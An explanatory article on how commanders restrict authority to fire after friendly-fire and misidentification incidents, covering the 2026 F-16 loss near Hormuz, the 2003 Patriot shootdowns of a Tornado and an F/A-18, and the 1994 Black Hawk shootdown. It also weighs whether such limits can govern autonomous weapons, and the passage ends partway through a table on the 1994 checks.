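# Limits on the use of force after friendly fire and misidentification, and whether they can govern autonomous systems

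## How the use of force is authorised and what changes after a mistake

Friendly fire, or fratricide, is a mistaken attack by a force on its own or allied personnel or equipment. Armed forces try to prevent it with radios that mark friendly aircraft, reserved flight routes, training, and orders about who may fire at what. When these measures fail, commanders often tighten those orders first, because they can rewrite an order in an afternoon, while a new sensor takes years. They do much the same after a crew mistakes civilians for fighters and attacks them. These restrictions developed around human crews. Some weapons now select and engage targets themselves, and governments, soldiers and campaigners disagree about whether the same restrictions can govern them.

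On 4 December 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected off Oman and survived. Two days later US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The finding is preliminary, and Slayton (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet (*F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). According to the command, Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at merchant ships and US forces in the area. A US official told CNN that near-fratricide had been common in the strait, because defending ships means flying close to drones and missiles, where it is "hard to tell what's what" (quoted in The Daily Beast, *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*).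 On 6 December the Pentagon also said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted by another U.S. aircraft* (2026).

Suppose that on the following night another American pilot picks up a small, fast contact near a tanker. The pilot's commander could leave the rules alone, demand better evidence before anyone fires, or take the decision away from the pilot. The commander has to choose the rule before knowing whether the contact will be another F-16, in which case caution would save a colleague, or a cruise missile, which would get closer to the tanker during any delay.

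### From detection to firing

An engagement begins when a radar, camera or other sensor detects an object. The crew, or software working for it, then classifies the object as an airliner, fighter, drone, ballistic missile or something else, usually from its speed, height, size and flight path. Identification is a separate step that establishes whose object it is. This is often harder, because two fighters of the same type give much the same radar echo whichever air force flies them.

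The main tool for identifying aircraft at a distance is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an aircraft answers a coded query to show that it is friendly. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence proves little, because the aircraft may be hostile, a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded, or a civilian aircraft without the military equipment. Crews therefore also look for other evidence, such as where the aircraft took off, what signals it emits, and whether it is keeping to a route and height that the command has reserved for friendly traffic.

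After a target is identified, someone decides whether the orders in force permit a shot, and the crew fires or holds fire. The crew can still abort by cancelling a launch order or, with some guided missiles, by breaking off the attack in flight. It has little time to do so; for example, a missile travelling at a kilometre a second reaches a target ten kilometres away in ten seconds.

A mistake early in this chain carries through to the later steps unless somebody catches it. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier in its own group. At the time, American forces in the Red Sea were regularly shooting down drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. *U.S. ship shoots down jet in friendly fire over Red Sea*, by Brasch and Lamothe, quotes an official who said the ship used an SM-2 surface-to-air missile. Both of the jet's crew survived. The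 missile hit the aircraft the ship had fired at, and the error was in firing at that aircraft.

Commanders most visibly give or withhold permission at the decision to fire. They can also limit the use of force earlier, by setting the standard an identification must meet or by closing an area to fire before any object appears in it. After launch, they can keep a veto while the missile is in the air.

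### Orders, evidence and authority

Rules of engagement are a command's orders on when, where, against whom and with whose permission its forces may use force. They cannot authorise anything the law of armed conflict forbids, but they can be stricter than the law, for instance to keep a war from spreading across a border. Some are standing rules and others apply to one operation. Commanders can change them by message at short notice, and they usually keep the details secret so that the enemy cannot exploit them.

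The rules give two grounds for firing. If a senior authority declares an enemy force hostile, crews may attack its members because they belong to it, once they have identified them. Without a declaration, crews may attack people only because of what they do or are visibly about to do. The decision to fire therefore depends entirely on identification after a declaration, but without one crews must also judge behaviour.

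Positive identification is the evidence the rules require before a shot, and it falls short of certainty. US ground forces have commonly worked with a standard of "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one. In air defence, the term has the more technical meaning of identification based on the object's own characteristics, such as its appearance, radar signature, emissions or answer to an IFF query. Crews distinguish this from procedural identification, in which they infer that an aircraft is friendly because it is in the right corridor at the right time. Two units with orders to obtain positive identification can require very different amounts of proof.

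Engagement authority is the power to order or permit a particular attack, and it belongs to a named person or level of command. In air defence, senior commanders hold it first and delegate it downwards, often by type of target. For example, a missile battery may be allowed to fire at ballistic missiles on its own but need permission from a higher headquarters to fire at an aircraft. It has more freedom against ballistic missiles because they arrive within minutes and friendly aircraft do not normally fly like them.

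Nearly all of these restrictions carry an exception for self-defence. Under the standing US rules, a unit commander keeps both the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever else the orders restrict. Allies set the bounds of self-defence somewhat differently, according to their own law. The exception is hard to do without, because no force will order its people not to defend themselves. But it weakens every limit that includes it. A crew that mistakes a returning jet for an incoming missile believes it is under attack, so the exception allows the mistaken shot that the limit was meant to prevent.

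Air-defence forces in the United States and the rest of NATO reduce much of the guidance on when to fire to three control states, which a commander can change by radio. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

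Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how a crew may treat an unknown object, one that is not clearly a friend or an enemy. Under weapons free, a crew can sometimes shoot down an aircraft solely because it did not answer an IFF query. Under weapons tight, the crew has to find out more or let the object pass. Commanders can set the states separately by area, hour and type of target, so one battery may be tight for aircraft and free for missiles.

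### What commanders change after a mistake

A post-incident limit is a restriction on authority to fire that a commander imposes because of a mistaken engagement. Five kinds recur, and each shifts risk from firing by mistake to failing to fire at a real threat.

| Limit | Step of the chain it changes | Error it should prevent | Opposite error it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt: the weapon or unit stops firing, usually until an inquiry reports | Fire | A repeat of a fault that nobody has yet found | Real threats pass through the area that the weapon covered |
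| Confirmed-target rule: fire only at targets identified to a stated standard | Identify | A shot at an unknown object that is a friend or a civilian | A crew holds fire at an enemy that never gives enough evidence |
| Higher-authority rule: a more senior command takes the decision | Decide | A shot by a crew with a partial or false picture | Permission comes too late, or the link to the command fails |
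| Ban on automatic mode: the weapon fires only if an operator approves | Decide | A shot that follows from a software error before anyone stops it | Operators cannot keep up with a fast or massed attack |
| Limits of place, time or target type | Decide, in advance and for whole classes of object | A shot where friends or civilians are likely to be | An enemy uses the protected area, hour or category |

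Commanders can order a halt before they know what went wrong, which makes it the natural choice in the first hours. Halting a battery for a day or two adds little risk if fighters and other batteries can cover the same area, but if it was the only defence of a port, the halt leaves the port open to attack.

A confirmed-target rule is more selective, but how well it works depends as much on the mix of traffic as on the quality of the sensors. In an invented example, 1,000 friendly objects and 20 hostile ones pass a battery on a quiet day. Under a loose standard, the crew recognises 95 per cent of the hostile objects and mistakes 2 per cent of the friendly ones for hostile, so it fires at 19 hostile objects and 20 friendly ones. A stricter standard cuts the mistakes to 0.2 per cent of friendly objects, but only 80 per cent of the hostile objects meet it, so the crew fires at 16 hostile objects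 and 2 friendly ones. The crew therefore fires at 18 fewer friendly objects under the stricter standard, but three more hostile ones get through.

In a mass attack with 200 hostile objects and 50 friendly ones, the battery shoots down one friendly aircraft under the loose standard. Under the strict standard it probably shoots down none, but 30 more threats get through. The same order that is plainly good on the quiet day is probably bad in the mass attack, unless other weapons stop the threats that the battery lets through.

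Better evidence usually takes more time or a closer look. A pilot who approaches a contact near Hormuz to identify it also flies into the crowd of drones and missiles that made identification difficult.

A higher-authority rule helps if the senior command knows something that the crew does not. It may have the flight plans, a picture that combines many radars, or contact with the air force whose jet is returning. If it has only the crew's track with the crew's wrong label, the rule adds delay but no information. The rule also conflicts with the way most Western forces prefer to work. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command as a philosophy in which leaders set the intent and the acceptable risk and trust subordinates to make local decisions, and notes that NATO has adopted it across the alliance. Moving the decision to fire upwards withdraws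 part of that trust from competent crews as well as from the one that erred.

Limits on place, time and target type mean that nobody has to make a fine judgement at the moment of firing. A crew can check whether a contact is inside a closed corridor far more easily than whether it is a friend. But the enemy can watch which routes the defenders do not fire on, and fly along them.

Commanders can impose several of these limits at once. This is sensible when they do not yet know the cause of the mistake, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards which limits helped.

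### Approval, veto or neither

The ban on an automatic mode depends on distinguishing three levels of human control over a weapon. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot air-defence missile, which US forces used to shoot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, has both modes. Other weapons, once activated, give operators no chance to approve or stop firing.

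The semi-automatic and automatic modes of an air-defence weapon may look alike in routine use, when the screen shows the same track with the same label and the operator agrees with it. They differ when the operator does nothing, whether because they freeze, are busy with another target or have lost the data link. A semi-automatic weapon then holds fire, while an automatic one fires. The choice of mode therefore determines whether the error that follows from human inaction is a failure to engage a real threat or an attack on a misidentified target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from engaging targets after communications failed, unless an authorised person had already selected those targets.

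The usefulness of a veto also depends on how much time the operator has to use it. If a weapon fires four seconds after displaying a target, the operator has four seconds to notice the track, doubt the label, find a reason to object and press a key. An approval step sets no such deadline, although an incoming missile still limits the time to decide.

Public debate usually describes human control over weapons in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon needs their approval, "on the loop" when they can only intervene, and "out of the loop" when neither applies. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) roughly matches being in the loop to the US category of semi-autonomous weapons and being on the loop to operator-supervised ones, and finds that people often confuse the terms. The two sets of terms correspond only loosely. For example,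 US usage counts a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even though nobody approves anything after launch.

Before the US revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in it, contrary to the belief that the policy required one (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*). The phrase has since entered American targeting doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised principles, which it did not publish. In them it describes current systems as "human in the loop" because a person initiates the action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried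 by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A person overseeing such systems would veto actions rather than approve them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. This follows the 2023 US definition, which Hepworth and colleagues consider the most cited. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it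 defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has barely changed.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. They attribute versions of it to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which refers to autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets, and to campaigners who want to restrict such weapons. They consider it too broad because it does not require artificial intelligence and covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines, all of which armies have had for decades. Governments exempt the awkward cases. The US directive of 2012, for example, did not apply to mines.

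Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ on two points, one of which is lethality. In 2026, a group of government experts that meets under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on a definition that covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which it describes as able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that requiring lethality narrows the definition much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people when it lands on a town.

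The larger disagreement is about how sophisticated a machine must be to count as autonomous. British doctrine of 2017 reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition was chosen to support that statement. The ministry relaxed the wording in 2022, but its definition remained more demanding than the standard one. According to Hepworth and colleagues, China did something similar in 2018, when it backed a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them by criteria that the researchers consider technologically and logically implausible. An air-defence battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not under one as demanding as the British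 definition of 2017. The American definition is still unclear about a battery whose crew has switched the automatic mode off, because it depends on what a weapon "can" do and the battery still has that mode.

Before an autonomous weapon is activated, someone sets its target profile, meaning the sensor features that the weapon treats as marking a target, and the area and length of time in which it may operate. Whoever activates the weapon authorises attacks in advance on anything that fits, without knowing which object that will be. This changes what each post-incident limit can do. Limits on place and time apply almost unchanged. A confirmed-target rule has to be part of the profile, in terms that a sensor can measure. A higher-authority rule can govern the activation, but it can govern individual shots only if the designers have built in a pause for approval. Banning automatic mode on a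 weapon that has no other mode halts its use altogether.

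## The Patriot missile in Iraq in 2003: two limits on an automated weapon

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders restricted their Patriot air-defence missiles twice in two weeks. After a battery shot down a British Tornado, they ordered launchers kept on standby so that someone would check again before launching a missile. That order was still in force ten days later, when another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The US Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire. The Patriot could already select and engage targets by itself, so the two orders were an early trial of limiting such a weapon after an incident.

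### An automatic mode from an older weapon

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch the radar tracks on screens. Several batteries answer to a battalion command centre. Much of what outsiders know about how the crews worked with the software comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

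In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a missile defence that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once an operator gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran nearly all of the engagement. Hawley considers this reasonable for a weapon meant for the opening of a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a very high risk of error. The Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where software is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

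When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired ballistic missiles, and crews switched to automatic because an operator could not carry out every step of an interception in time. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and in Hawley's view the Army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode far more than it should have. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

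According to Hawley, once crews had switched on the automatic mode, they had few ways to influence an engagement short of stopping it. When commanders in 2003 wanted to add a pause for thought while keeping the mode's speed, they had to improvise one.

### The Tornado

The Patriots were sent to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft. In effect, a limit on target type was already in place. In April 2003, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when no Iraqi aircraft had flown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. In both shootdowns, however,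 the crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, the crew of a US battery watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

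*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives a British board of inquiry's findings on how this happened. The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria that covered the many types available worldwide, and these were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's IFF query was a poor check on the software's label, because the lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria that had helped to produce it.

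The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though having them could not have helped if the power fault had disabled the whole transponder.

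The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without proper links to higher command, not that a machine chose to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with battalion headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew decided to launch, but they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, that picture would have shown them a pair of aircraft, and the other Tornado's IFF was working.

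Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds for the decision (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users). The Cove gives three minutes from the first wrong label to the Tornado's destruction, so the figures may cover different intervals. The board believed a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

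The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement. According to The Cove, the battery was at weapons tight, which allows crews to fire only at targets confirmed as hostile, but the software's misidentification of the jet was enough to meet that requirement.

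A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the radar, and nobody was hurt. Coyle thought the pilot might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi site. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes a pilot who was relieved because Patriots had regularly been locking on to friendly jets: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." A limit on launching Patriot missiles could not have prevented the incident, because a battery that is forbidden to fire still tracks aircraft with its radar.

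### Launchers on standby

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement. They could have ordered every battery into semi-automatic mode instead, but Hawley says that defending against ballistic missiles requires more automation than that mode provides.

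The effect of the launcher setting depended on the mode:

| Launcher setting | Battery in semi-automatic mode | Battery in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No shot | No shot |
| Ready | A shot if an operator approves it | A shot at any track that meets the criteria, unless an operator stops it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its battalion as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre marked the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and calculated that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the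 threat was real.

There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of the Patriot, suspected that batteries close to one another were picking up each other's radar signals. If Postol is right, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed to the operators, because one source of interference could have produced a false track on both.

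The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at the battalion, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as one became ready. The battery used the PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. Because there was no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was alone in the aircraft, died.

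The director's order would have been harmless with the batteries in semi-automatic mode, since somebody would still have had to approve the shot. In automatic mode, only keeping the launchers on standby prevented them from firing. Under the standby limit, nobody could ready the launchers without also permitting them to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A cautious officer would also naturally ready the launchers when a missile seems to be seconds away.

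Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do and correct it in time when it does something else. On 2 April the director expected a pause, but the system was set to fire. The crew could still have aborted the Patriot missile in flight, but only if someone realised within seconds that something had gone wrong. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit a friendly aircraft. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes them as euphoric when their screens showed the target destroyed.

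The official account differs from Hawley's on what the battalion ordered. According to The Washington Post, the Central Command summary states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details of the violations. Riggs, a television reporter who had been with the battalion before the shootdown, relied on unnamed sources for the night itself, and they support Hawley. In their version, the order to bring up the launchers "cocked the gun", and the missiles launched before anyone could check the target's flight data. Riggs also reported that none of the battalion's electronic recorders was working, so investigators could not reconstruct the sequence from data.

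The remedy depends on which account is right. If Hawley is right, the standby limit failed because of how it interacted with the automatic mode, and a separate approval step or a clear display of the mode might have prevented the shot. If the centre did order a launch, an officer took the second look that commanders wanted but approved the shot based on the same false track. An extra approval step or a clearer display would not have helped in that case, because the officer needed information from another source, such as the Navy, which knew where its jets were.

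The other F/A-18 of the pair also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screen of another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles further south. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited, examined the flight data and held fire. They had more time because they were further from the front. The crew that shot down White's jet could have called up the same kind of data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

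An Army board later recommended that the tactical director be formally reprimanded for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The Air Force takes over the decision

Patriot units belong to the Army, but in Iraq they fought under the Air Force's operational control, as is usual. After the second shootdown, the Air Force prohibited them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

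This was a higher-authority rule in an extreme form, without the usual exception for self-defence. The crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in self-defence, and the battery that shot down the F/A-18 had calculated that the false missile was heading towards it. A rule with the self-defence exception would have permitted the first shot and quite possibly the second.

Hawley judges that the order "took Patriot out of the fight". A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to report it, wait for a decision and still fire. The Patriots did not fire again during the campaign. They had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, which Hawley calls luck.

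No Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft after the order, but this is weak evidence that the order worked. The Defense Science Board counts 30 days of war, and the order covered roughly the second half. Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks. If the risk had stayed at that average of one a week, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of two weeks without a shootdown.

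Riggs's sources say that the officers of the battery that had fired also stopped trusting the system. They say that on the day after White's death, the battery saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with its battalion. It had authority to shoot in that situation, but its officers believed the tracks were friendly aircraft and did nothing. If this is accurate, the Air Force's order had not yet reached the battery or did not apply when it was cut off, and the crew's distrust of the system protected the aircraft that day.

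The harm the order could have done is equally uncertain, because no battery faced an incoming missile while it was in force. Earlier in the campaign, the harm might have been serious. On 20 March a Patriot battery shot down an Iraqi missile over Kuwait, and Army commanders credited the battery with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Under the later order, that battery would have had to ask the Air Force before firing.

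Hawley's account, if correct, shows that a routine order can undo a pause that commanders have added to an automatic weapon. The 2003 campaign alone cannot show how often this would happen, or whether a well-designed pause would have held. It provides even less evidence about the Air Force's order, which was never tested by an attack.

### How often the Patriots were wrong

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent, which Hawley called unacceptable in a 2007 report. Ding also counts the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar, which makes three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent.

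The two shootdowns were rare relative to the amount of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot might have observed a friendly aircraft. By that estimate, fewer than one in a million of these occasions led to a mistaken shot.

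All of these rates are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A pilot planning a flight would care most about the one in 20,000, while an officer deciding whether to approve a shot would care about the two in 11, because it shows how often the weapon was wrong when it fired. The board put friendly flights at about 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate produces some mistaken shots.

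A limit on firing would put at risk Patriot's success against ballistic missiles. The board judged eight of the nine engagements in 2003 successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking missile caused damage or deaths. The Army claimed nine out of nine. There was reason for caution, because the Army had claimed hits on 45 of the 47 Scud missiles that Patriots engaged in 1991, and a congressional study later found good evidence for no more than four. But the 2003 finding came from an outside board that relied on other sensors.

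### Where the investigators put the blame

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the laboratory read the inquiry files, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

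They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. The Patriot's designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army drilled crews in fixed routines, put inexperienced soldiers in key posts and taught them to trust the system "without question". This led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An Army board concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a lethal weapon.

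The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. The encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriots, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not share a common picture of the airspace, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks rather than to airspace crowded with friendly jets. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to make that control possible.

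Ding places more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, put off most testing with soldiers until the design was nearly finished, when basic changes were no longer practical. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the faulty IFF left them with too little time and information to overrule the software. Hawley agrees that the trouble began in development, but also wants crews with much more expertise.

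The events of 2003 give Hawley some support. Alpha Battery's officers had the same type of equipment and a similar false track, and they avoided a shootdown by checking the data. The British board also thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Ding's objection is stronger for the battery whose crew believed they had seconds to live. More training might have taught them which data to check first, but it could not have given them the extra time that Alpha Battery had.

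The people at risk also did not hear about known faults. Riggs reports that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. An internal Army report later concluded that sharing this experience could have reduced the problem. In Kuwait, before the war began, Riggs's team watched a Raytheon employee burst into a command post, shouting at soldiers not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy F/A-18. White's father said the pilots received no warning until a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado.

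### What changed afterwards

The Army gave battalion command centres satellite radios that linked them by voice and data to the headquarters with authority over identification and engagement, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also changed the software that classified objects and matched tracks from different radars. The radios made it more practical to require permission from a higher authority, because a battery could reach the people who gave it, and those people had more information than the battery's own track.

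The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the RAF also planned to fit its whole Tornado GR4 fleet with a newer IFF system by mid-2007.

The Army then tried a larger change in how it decided to fire. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy cruisers, and considered letting this larger team take over the decision from the soldiers in the trucks. Hawley's group observed the preparation and testing of the new arrangement, and of software meant to correct the faults of 2003, in 2005 and 2006. Crews completed their training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that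 lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent".

By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had accepted that the Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the decision to fire, and begun to train crews on incidents like those of 2003. Trainees learned to question and check the system's labels. But their training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

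Hawley therefore argues that a rule requiring human control can mean very little in practice. An operator who lacks the skill to question the software's recommendations will approve all of them, which in effect makes the weapon fully automatic. Hawley still supports automatic operation against a mass ballistic missile attack, because such an attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

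Hawley wrote in 2017 that limits on firing similar to those of 2003 were still in place and that the Air Force retained the authority for any Patriot shot. The U.S. Air Force tells the commander in charge of an area's air defence to delegate authority to the lowest practical level, within the rules of engagement and the defence plan. In the spring of 2026, four weeks into the war with Iran, the retired Patriot commander David Shank said that a human decision maker still directs a lower unit to engage a specific target (*The War Zone*, "Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages", 2026). By then, batteries were facing large barrages of missiles and drones, which they had not faced while the Air Force's 2003 order was in force.

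## What limits on human forces achieved and what they cost

The two Patriot orders of 2003 lasted only weeks, and the second was never tested against an enemy missile. Commanders have kept limits on pilots, ships' crews and ground troops for much longer, and in Afghanistan the United Nations counted civilian deaths before and after one such limit took effect. Limits on people have probably saved lives, but mainly where crews had time to wait and somebody checked that they waited.

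### The rules over northern Iraq in 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The F-15 pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew.

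The pilots were already required to confirm a target before firing. According to Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, crews had to identify an unknown aircraft by any means available, including flight plans, electronic queries and eyesight, and to intercept it for a closer look when feasible. Once they had identified it as an Iraqi military aircraft, they could destroy it whatever it was doing. The lead pilot testified that the rules required proof that the helicopters were "definitely not friendlies".

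As a second safeguard, the Airspace Control Order, the rulebook for flights in the zone, required crews to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS radar aircraft that controlled the day's flights. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found that this officer had the authority to stop an engagement. Officials told the agency that they had designed the order to slow encounters down so that headquarters could check them.

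Accounts differ on whether the pilots also needed permission to fire. Leveson, Allen and Storey write in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the pilots had to wait for the officer's approval, while Eflein writes that they needed no clearance. The passages that GAO quotes require only a report, which would have given the officer a chance to veto the shot.

### Five checks in eight minutes

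The lead pilot fired about eight minutes after first detecting a low, slow contact. In that time the pilots made most of the checks the rules called for, and each check gave a misleading result.

| Check | What the pilots learned | Why it misled them |
|---|---|---|
| Flight schedule | No friendly helicopters in the zone | The schedule listed the helicopters only as flying "as required", and the summary in the cockpit left them out |
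| IFF query | No lasting friendly reply | The helicopters were using the code for Turkey, but this does not fully explain the silence |
| Call to the AWACS | First nothing on the radar, then an unidentified return | A different controller was handling the helicopters, on a different radio frequency |
| Visual pass | Two Hinds | The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that looked like a Hind's weapon mounts |
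| Wingman's confirmation | "Tally two" | The wingman meant only that there were two helicopters |

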